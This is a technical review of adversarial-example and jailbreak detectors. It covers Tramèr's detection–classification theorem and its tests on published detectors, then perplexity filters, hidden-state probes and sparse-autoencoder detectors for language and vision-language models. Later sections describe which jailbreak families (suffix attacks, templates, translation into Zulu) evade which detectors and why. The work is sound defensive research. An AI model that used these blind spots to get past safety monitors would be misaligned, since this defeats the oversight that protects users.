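The detector is robust on this photograph because every pixel value from 92 to 108 leads to "truck" or a rejection. If the attacker changes the pixel to 104, the detector rejects the image. The new classifier then searches the values from 100 to 108, of which the detector accepts only 100 to 103, and returns "truck". If the attacker could move the pixel by 5 instead of 4, the search around 105 would extend to 109, and the classifier might return "frog". The guarantee therefore holds only up to half the detector's distance.

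The general proof uses the triangle inequality. If the attacker moves x to x̂ and the search then finds x′,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

In the example, this is 4 + 4 = 8. A detector that is robust on x gives the correct label to every input it accepts within ε of x, so it labels x′ correctly. The search always succeeds because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the detector's, since it repeats every label the detector gives.

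Limits that apply to all classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. Suppose any classifier with good clean accuracy on some task has a robust risk of at least 30% at distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have a robust risk with detection of at least 30% at distance 2ε, since otherwise the construction would produce a classifier with a robust risk below 30% at distance ε. (The paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.) Known limits of this kind include a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and the larger amount of training data that robustness requires.

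### From a classifier to a detector

A classifier that is robust at ε/2 also yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If one exists, the detector rejects x̂.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "truck" for pixel values from 96 to 104 and "frog" from 105 up. At the clean value of 100, the search covers 96 to 104 and finds only "truck", so the detector accepts the image. At 108, the classifier outputs "frog", but the search covers 104 to 112 and finds "truck" at 104, so the detector rejects the image.

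The proof uses the midpoint between the clean image and the attacked one. This midpoint is within ε/2 of both images, so a classifier robust at ε/2 labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels the attacked image, the two labels differ and the search finds the disagreement. Tramèr states the result for any distance measure, but this step needs one for which midpoints exist, such as L2 or L∞.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result, such as 010 or 110, is not a valid word. Choosing the nearest valid word corrects one flipped digit but not two, because 000 with two digits flipped, such as 110, is closer to 111. Clean images correspond to the valid words, and the attacker's changes to the noise.

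A detector has to create gaps between classes by rejecting the inputs that lie between them, whereas the inventor of a code can choose valid words that are far apart. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measure how far ordinary networks are from having such gaps. They sampled images to which a standard CIFAR-10 network gives one class a probability above 90%, which are the images that a softmax detector with a threshold of 0.1 would accept under that label. By their measure, the images accepted for one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about ten for real photographs of the class. A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image, including photographs of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to be more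 robust, but even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than real photographs.

### How much rejection could help

A factor of two in the distance can still make a large difference to accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024) uses a small, adversarially trained ResNet-18 as a baseline. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 84.59% on clean images, 68.88% under attack at 4/255 and 49.12% at 8/255. If these attacks found every error, the detector built from this network would have a robust accuracy with detection of 68.88% at 8/255, almost 20 points more than the network achieves without rejection.

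The gain comes with much lower accuracy on clean images. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within 4/255 of it, so the two together would answer correctly on only 68.88% of clean images, compared with 84.59% for the classifier alone.

A detector built this way may also reject images with harmless noise. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) considers a stricter requirement, under which the system must label images correctly after changes of up to αε and may reject them only after larger ones. If the detector searches within δε of each input, the original classifier has to be robust at

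ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this is Tramèr's ε/2. If ε is 8/255 and the system must not reject changes of up to 2/255, α is 1/4, the best δ is 3/8, and the classifier has to be robust at 5/255. The ResNet-18's accuracy at that distance was 64.31%, so tolerating small changes would lower its accuracy by less than five points.

### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr's classifier can't be run on a realistic detector, because searching the region around a photograph for an input the detector accepts is a hard optimisation problem for a deep network. If the search misses an accepted input and the classifier guesses at random, the guarantee fails. An efficient detector could therefore exist even if no efficient classifier is equally robust. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which robust classification is possible but computationally infeasible, and the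 theorem doesn't rule out practical detectors for these tasks.

Tramèr doubts that computing power is the main obstacle for photographs. The construction uses an already trained detector and needs no further training data, so it would turn a strong detector into a strong classifier using only more computation per image. But adversarially trained networks could already classify all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack and failed on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. Later work weakens this argument, because generative models can use computing power to produce training images. The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% at 8/255, three points above the previous record. More computation helps slowly, however. The paper estimates that matching human performance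 would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. That estimate is for training, whereas Tramèr's classifier needs the extra computation when classifying each image.

The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which can change one small area of an image by any amount, have no such distance. For example, a small patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right together make a change that no single small patch can cover.

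Other results concern systems that receive a whole set of unlabelled test images before answering. *Rejectron*, an algorithm in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), places no limit on how far an attacker may change the test images. It trains a classifier h, then searches for another classifier that agrees with h on the n training images but disagrees with it on many test images. It rejects inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until the remaining disagreement is small. Each disagreement on a training image carries a penalty of (n + 1)/n, which is more than the largest possible gain from the test images, so the second classifier must agree with h on all the training images.

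*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) applies Tramèr's rejection rule to systems that adapt to the submitted images, but finds that the robust distance does not double. The proof of doubling needs a classifier that is correct everywhere within ε/2 of the clean image. These systems have guarantees only around the submitted images, which the attacker may already have perturbed, so the paper searches within ε/3.

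### A test of plausibility

Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This result is hard to judge directly, because detectors have no long-standing record to compare it with. By the theorem, however, it implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2022, the best known figure for networks trained without additional data was about 79%. Either the detector's designers had achieved a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks they tested it with were too weak.

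The gap is smaller today. RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 track at 4/255, but Bunzel gives the record at 8/255 as 75.28%, and the same network must do at least as well at the smaller distance. For the ResNet-18 above, accuracy at 4/255 lies 56% of the way from its accuracy at 8/255 to its clean accuracy. If the record network, which scores 93.6% on clean images, follows the same pattern, it would reach roughly 85% at 4/255. A claim of 90% would then still be a record, but by about five points instead of eleven.

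Accuracy under known attacks is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. The record network uses the *MeanSparse* method, which partly hides the gradients that attacks rely on. Without it, the network scored 73.71%. *MeanSparse* also tested the ResNet-18 against an attack adapted to the method, and most of the improvement survived. If classifiers' true accuracy is lower than measured, a detector's claim can pass the test when it should have raised suspicion.

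*Adversarial Robustness Limits* estimated a human limit of about 90% accuracy at a distance of 8/255. A detector with much more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that is more accurate than people at 8/255, even though a detector can reject an image that no longer fits its label and still count as robust.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors. Besides familiar ones, the list includes detectors by Yin and colleagues, by Li and colleagues, who studied generative classifiers, and by Jha and colleagues, who examined which parts of the input a decision depends on. Most of the papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, so he calculated a lower bound from their other figures:

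robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's error on clean images

For Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector, the bound is 100% − 20% − 19% − 5% = 56%. This calculation subtracts an image twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it, so the paper's implied claim may be stronger. The table's last column gives the accuracy, at half the distance, of the strongest classifier Tramèr used for comparison.

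| Dataset | Detector | Distance | Detector's claim, at least | Classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | LID | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
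| CIFAR-10 | NIC | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise and logits | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis sum | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Feature squeezing | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | NIC | L∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Principal components | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

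Raghuram's detector and NIC each appear twice. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors would imply a classifier better than any Tramèr knew of. The exceptions are the noise test by Roth and colleagues and the detector by Jha and colleagues. Raghuram's MNIST result cannot be a worst case, because a distance of 8.9 is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8.

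A paper's measurements can be correct even if its detector fails the test. Most of the 14 papers used fixed attacks that did not target the detector, and the detectors may well have caught those attacks at the stated rates. Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case, and a failed test shows that the same rates are very unlikely to hold against every attack within the given perturbation distance.

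Several of the claims remain implausible by current standards. NIC's result on CIFAR-10 would require a classifier with 96% accuracy at 2/255, but Bunzel's figures imply that no model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 tracks reaches 96% even on clean images. The Mahalanobis sum implies an accuracy of 81% at 10/255, and Li's detector implies 80% at 13/255. Both are above the record at 8/255, which is an easier distance. On ImageNet, the principal-component detector implies 76% at 5/255, but the record that *MeanSparse* reported in 2024 was 62.12% at 4/255. NIC's ImageNet claim implies 68% at 1/255, which no longer looks remarkable because the network behind that record has a clean accuracy of 78.86%. Yu's two-point margin may also have disappeared.

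Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector is secure. The noise test passed comfortably, even though the attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

### Certified detectors

Some defences are supported by a proof of robustness rather than by failed attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a program called a verifier can prove that the classifier is robust within ε. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, because no attack within ε can succeed on an image with such a proof. A network's true robust accuracy lies between the two.

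A certified classifier also makes the detector from the converse practical. The detector uses the verifier to try to prove that no input within ε/2 of the image has a different label, instead of searching for one, and rejects the image if the proof fails. The verifier sometimes fails on images for which the classifier is robust, so this detector rejects more clean images than an exact search would.

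Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. The classifier's certified accuracy was 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the detector's certified robust accuracy with detection was 37% and 32%. These results are almost exactly what we would expect from the theorem if detection and classification were equally well developed.

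The agreement is suggestive, but it rests on two pairs of figures from one dataset. Computation matters more for certified defences. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a classifier by checking every image within the distance, so it would not have been very surprising if a certified detector had done much better than the classifiers.

### The 2026 verifier

The paper by Vashagh and Razavi-Far on their adversarially trained verifier doesn't report robust accuracy with detection, but its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 allow a rough estimate, which is not the researchers' own. The classifier labels 93% of clean images correctly, the detector accepts about 94.5% of clean images, and it stops about 43% of successful attacks:

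0.93 × 0.945 × 0.43 ≈ 0.38

The theorem and the verifier's results together imply that a classifier with 38% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. This is plausible because the small ResNet-18 already reaches 68.88% at that perturbation size.

Multiplying the three shares assumes that they are independent. Tramèr's more cautious sum gives 30%. The attacks' preset target classes create a larger uncertainty. The estimate would stay at 38% if the same images resisted all nine wrong classes, but fewer than one image in 1,000 would resist them all if the outcomes for the nine classes were unrelated. The true figure is probably well inside this range, so 38% is best read as an upper estimate.

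The verifier's main experiments used a ResNet-18, so their results can be compared with those of a ResNet-18 without any detector. The plain network labels 84.59% of clean images correctly, while the system with the verifier gives a correct answer for about 88%. Under attack at 8/255, the plain network gets 49.12% right and the system with the verifier at most about 38%. The attacks differed, so the exact gap means little, but the verifier's advantage seems to be its accuracy on clean images.

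## The same test on language and vision-language models

A detector for a language model also computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input designed to get around the model's refusals. Vision-language models also take images as input, so an attacker can alter the pixels too, as with an image classifier.

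### No distance and no classes

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that researchers limited an adversarial image's distance from the original so that the correct label would stay the same. If an attacker replaces a truck with a frog, a classifier that answers "frog" is right. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original, because the model should not give dangerous instructions whatever the prompt. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, add that people don't check prompts by eye, so attackers gain little from making a change invisible. They suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead, and allowed 513,000 model evaluations in their tests. Tramèr's theorem depends on a distance limit, so without one it doesn't restrict how good a jailbreak detector could be.

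Success is also harder to define than it is for a classifier, where an attack succeeds if the label is wrong. Deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count any reply other than a refusal, even a harmless one, as a successful attack.

Many scores for image classifiers compare an input with training images of the predicted class. A language model's reply has no such class, so designers collect groups of reference prompts instead, and their choice of groups determines what the score detects. For example, if they count plainly worded harmful requests as malicious, the score detects harmful intent, but if they count them as normal, it detects wording that disguises such requests.

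Clean prompts also vary far more than the photographs in CIFAR-10. They include source code, algebra, single words and text in many languages.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of t tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits per token, which is the PixelCNN score applied to text.

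*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used a small model, GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of prompts with an adversarial suffix. The suffix is a string of about 20 tokens that an optimiser has found, and it usually reads as gibberish. Nearly 90% of these prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But the paper also tested roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. High perplexity was common among short phrases, code, mathematics and languages other than English.

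Many of the high-scoring ordinary prompts were very short, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, because these read like ordinary text.

Averaging over a long prompt can also hide a suffix. If 100 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the next 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 56. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and uses the highest perplexity of any window, which is 10,000 in this example.

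The threshold was the highest score among the plainly worded harmful requests in the AdvBench collection. The windowed filter caught every suffix attack and accepted every AdvBench request. It rejected an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions from a different collection, with rates from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which language model computed the perplexity.

Jain and colleagues also tried an attack whose objective included perplexity. At the highest weight on perplexity for which the attack still had some effect, only 20% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising over text, which changes in whole tokens instead of small steps. However, a failed automated search is even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images, since Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do.

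### Distances between hidden states

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. A 32-layer model given a 200-token prompt produces 6,400 hidden states. To use the Mahalanobis distance, a designer must first choose which hidden states to measure, and then which prompts to measure from.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) fits one mean and one covariance matrix to features of legitimate prompts, both harmless and harmful, and rejects prompts that lie too far away. *TrajGuard* (2026) compresses the hidden states by principal component analysis and fits one Gaussian to benign prompts and one to malicious prompts at each layer it uses. It picks eight layers by measuring how far jailbreaks lie inside the malicious region. These jailbreaks share no prompts or templates with the test set, but the choice of layers still depends on attacks.

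For vision-language models, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) gives each reference dataset its own Gaussian and subtracts one distance from another:

s(x) = distance to the nearest benign dataset − distance to the nearest malicious dataset

An input at distances of 9 and 4 scores 5. An unfamiliar input at distances of 30 and 31 scores −1, so it looks more normal than an input halfway between the groups. ADA has the same weakness.

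Estimating the covariance is harder than for an image classifier. A hidden state with 4,096 values has about 8.4 million distinct covariances, and with fewer reference prompts than values, the matrix has no inverse. All three methods therefore use shrinkage, and the formula in the vision-language paper is

Σ̂ = (1 − λ) Σ_sample + λ v I

where v is the average variance and I the identity matrix. With λ = 0.1, every covariance between two different values shrinks by 10%, and every variance moves a tenth of the way towards the average.

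### Linear probes and the choice of token

A linear probe is a logistic regression on a hidden state h. Its score is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

with w and b fitted to examples of benign and malicious prompts, so the probe is a supervised detector. It takes almost no computation, because the model has already produced h. Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They found that existing designs had difficulty moving from short inputs to long ones, and that broad generalisation required both a suitable design and varied training data.

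High accuracy on data like the training data can be misleading. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes classified over 98% of prompts correctly when the test and training prompts came from the same source, but accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other sources. The paper's tentative explanation is that the probes had learned superficial patterns in the prompts instead of what makes a request harmful.

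Many probes read only the last token, because its hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained such probes on plainly worded prompts, then tested them on held-out harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. The probes caught about 95% of these requests without the templates but missed many with them. They also rejected many prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound unsafe.

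For 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the prompt. In every case, the probe gave a high score at the request and a low one at the end of the prompt. Taking the highest score over all tokens caught every jailbreak but also rejected every XSTest prompt. Each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 200 tokens independently had a 1% chance of a high score, 87% of clean prompts would contain at least one high score. A stricter threshold could help only a little, at least with Llama, because the highest score on harmless XSTest prompts averaged 0.998 out of 1.

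Doda then modelled the whole sequence of hidden states, using one statistical model for harmful prompts and another for benign ones. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, divided by the number of tokens. The table compares this score with the probe on the last token.

| Model | Last token, jailbreaks caught | Last token, XSTest rejected | Sequence, jailbreaks caught | Sequence, XSTest rejected |
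|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

Both methods learned only from plainly worded prompts. Doda presents the sequence score as a way to diagnose the probe's failures, not as a finished detector, and did not test it against attacks designed to evade it.

The designer can also change what the last token is. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction so it doesn't affect the reply. They read late layers, about two thirds of the way through the model, where they say benign and malicious prompts are easiest to separate linearly. They tested the probe only on datasets it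 had not seen in training.

With Llama, the instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points. Asking the model to sort the prompt into "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, raised it by 3.6 points, while an unrelated sentence had almost no effect. The request to classify therefore seems to matter more than the named categories. The gain was similar with Gemma but under one point with Qwen, whose AUC was already high. Classification instructions also generally helped probes that combine many tokens, though the best wording depended on the probe.

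### Counting sparse-autoencoder features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) studies attacks that alter an image so that a vision-language model describes something other than what the image shows. The detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a hidden state into a long list of features, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. The list has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 can be nonzero for each image token (the vector for one part of the image). The autoencoder is trained on 500,000 examples that include no attacks.

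Next, SAEgis selects the features that respond to attacks, using 800 clean and 100 attacked images. If a_{i,t} is the activation of feature i at token t, the feature's score on an image is

score_i(x) = max_t a_{i,t} · log(1 + number of tokens where a_{i,t} > 0)

A feature that peaks at 3 and is active at nine tokens scores 6.9, while one that peaks at 6 but is active at only one token scores 4.2. SAEgis subtracts each feature's average on clean images from its average on attacked ones and keeps the 256 features with the largest differences.

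For each new image, the detector counts how many of the selected features are active at each token, regardless of activation strength. The abnormality score N(x) is the average count per token. If an image had four tokens with 3, 5, 4 and 8 selected features active, N would be 5. The threshold is the 98th percentile of N on 100 separate clean images, for a target false positive rate of 2%.

SAEgis thus uses attacks to choose the features but not to set the threshold. The researchers also chose the layers and the number of features by testing on attacked images, including one combination of attack and datasets that reappears in the main results. With 100 calibration images, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. The actual false positive rate would typically differ from 2% by about 1.4 percentage points, even if new images came from the same source as the calibration images.

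The main baseline is a dense detector, which compares an image's original hidden states with the averages for clean and attacked images. The table shows versions of both detectors that combine three layers, tested on FOA-Attack, one of the study's two newer attacks. NIPS17 and LLaVA contain everyday images. The false positive rates are calculated from the reported precision, given that each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images.

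| Features from | Tested on | Dense, detection | Dense, false positives | SAEgis, detection | SAEgis, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 1% |
| NIPS17 | Medical images | 100% | 4% | 92% | 1% |
| LLaVA | Medical images | 100% | 43% | 93% | 2% |
| Medical images | NIPS17 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 22% |
| Medical images | LLaVA | 100% | 96% | 99% | 16% |

The sparse features transferred much better than the dense hidden states, but a detector prepared on medical images still rejected 16% to 22% of clean everyday images instead of 2%. The paper traces such errors to shifts in the clean scores. In one case, clean images from the new source activated more of the selected features, so the old threshold was too low.

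Combining layers mattered more when the detector was tested on a different attack from the one used to choose its features. With features chosen on SSA-CWA, an older attack, a SAEgis detector using only the layer that connects the vision and language parts caught 37% of FOA-Attack images on NIPS17. Using only the first vision layer, it caught 90%, and with three layers combined, 98%. The dense detector improved even more, from 3% with one layer to 100% with three, so sparse features were not necessary here. The autoencoder's reconstruction error, the kind of score that MagNet uses, hardly differed between clean and attacked images.

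All these results come from one model with three billion parameters and one instruction, "Describe this image." The attacks did not target the detector.

### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* measured more thoroughly how a change in clean inputs affects jailbreak detectors. It calibrated each detector on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and counted false positives on ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real chatbot users. It also recalibrated the detectors on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and measured detection again. The tests covered twelve families of published jailbreaks and four small open chat models from 2023 and 2024.

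Four of the five detectors use the model's internal signals:

- MTK ranks reference prompts by their closeness to the new prompt at each layer and looks for an unusual pattern across layers.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect compares hidden states with a pattern associated with refusals.
- A linear probe learns from the 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts that MTK uses as references.

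The fifth is windowed perplexity. The table gives the range over the four models. Detection is averaged over the twelve families, after recalibration on ToxicChat.

| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, 5% threshold from Dolly | Detection at a 5% target | Detection at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
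| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

With thresholds set on Dolly, the false positive rate exceeded the 5% target in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model on both ToxicChat and WildChat. With so few calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher. When *Beyond AUROC* calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false positive rate was lower than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real users' prompts, than from Dolly.

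One reason is that MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as benign references. New Dolly prompts resemble these and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and had the same problem.

Recalibration brought false positives close to the target but reduced detection. The linear probe's average detection rate over the four models fell from 84.1% with the Dolly threshold to 57.4% with the ToxicChat threshold. The scores had not changed, so the 84.1% depended on rejecting far more than 5% of real users' prompts. At a 1% false-positive target, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although AUCs reached 96.2%.

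### The jailbreaks that detectors missed

The averages don't show that a detector can miss almost all attacks from some families. SAA attacks combine a fixed template with an optimised suffix. At the 5% target, MTK caught only 0.2% of them on Llama-3, even though its AUC for them was 91.8%. It caught 11.4% on Llama-2 and 2.6% on Vicuna. On Mistral it caught all SAA attacks, but only 10.8% of AutoDAN attacks, which use automatically evolved jailbreak templates, and 12.4% of DrAttack attacks, which split a request into parts. It also caught only 3.4% of harmful requests translated into Zulu on Llama-2 and 10.8% on Vicuna.

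The other internal detectors often had such gaps too. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUC of 85% or higher but a detection rate below 20%. Windowed perplexity, the weakest detector on average, caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, so it could complement an internal detector.

Small changes in the threshold sometimes had a large effect on the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Most of the attacks' scores must therefore lie close together, just below the stricter threshold. At a target false positive rate of 1%, MTK detected none of these attacks.

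The choice of reference prompts mattered as well. *Beyond AUROC* replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but were not in the test set. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. (These are averages over three sets of references. The perfect result for SAA on Mistral came from the released configuration, and the median over 50 random configurations was 30.3%.)

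These rates count attack prompts rather than harm prevented. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had called harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detectors, and earlier work cited in *Beyond AUROC* shows that attackers who know about a detector can evade scores based on hidden states too.
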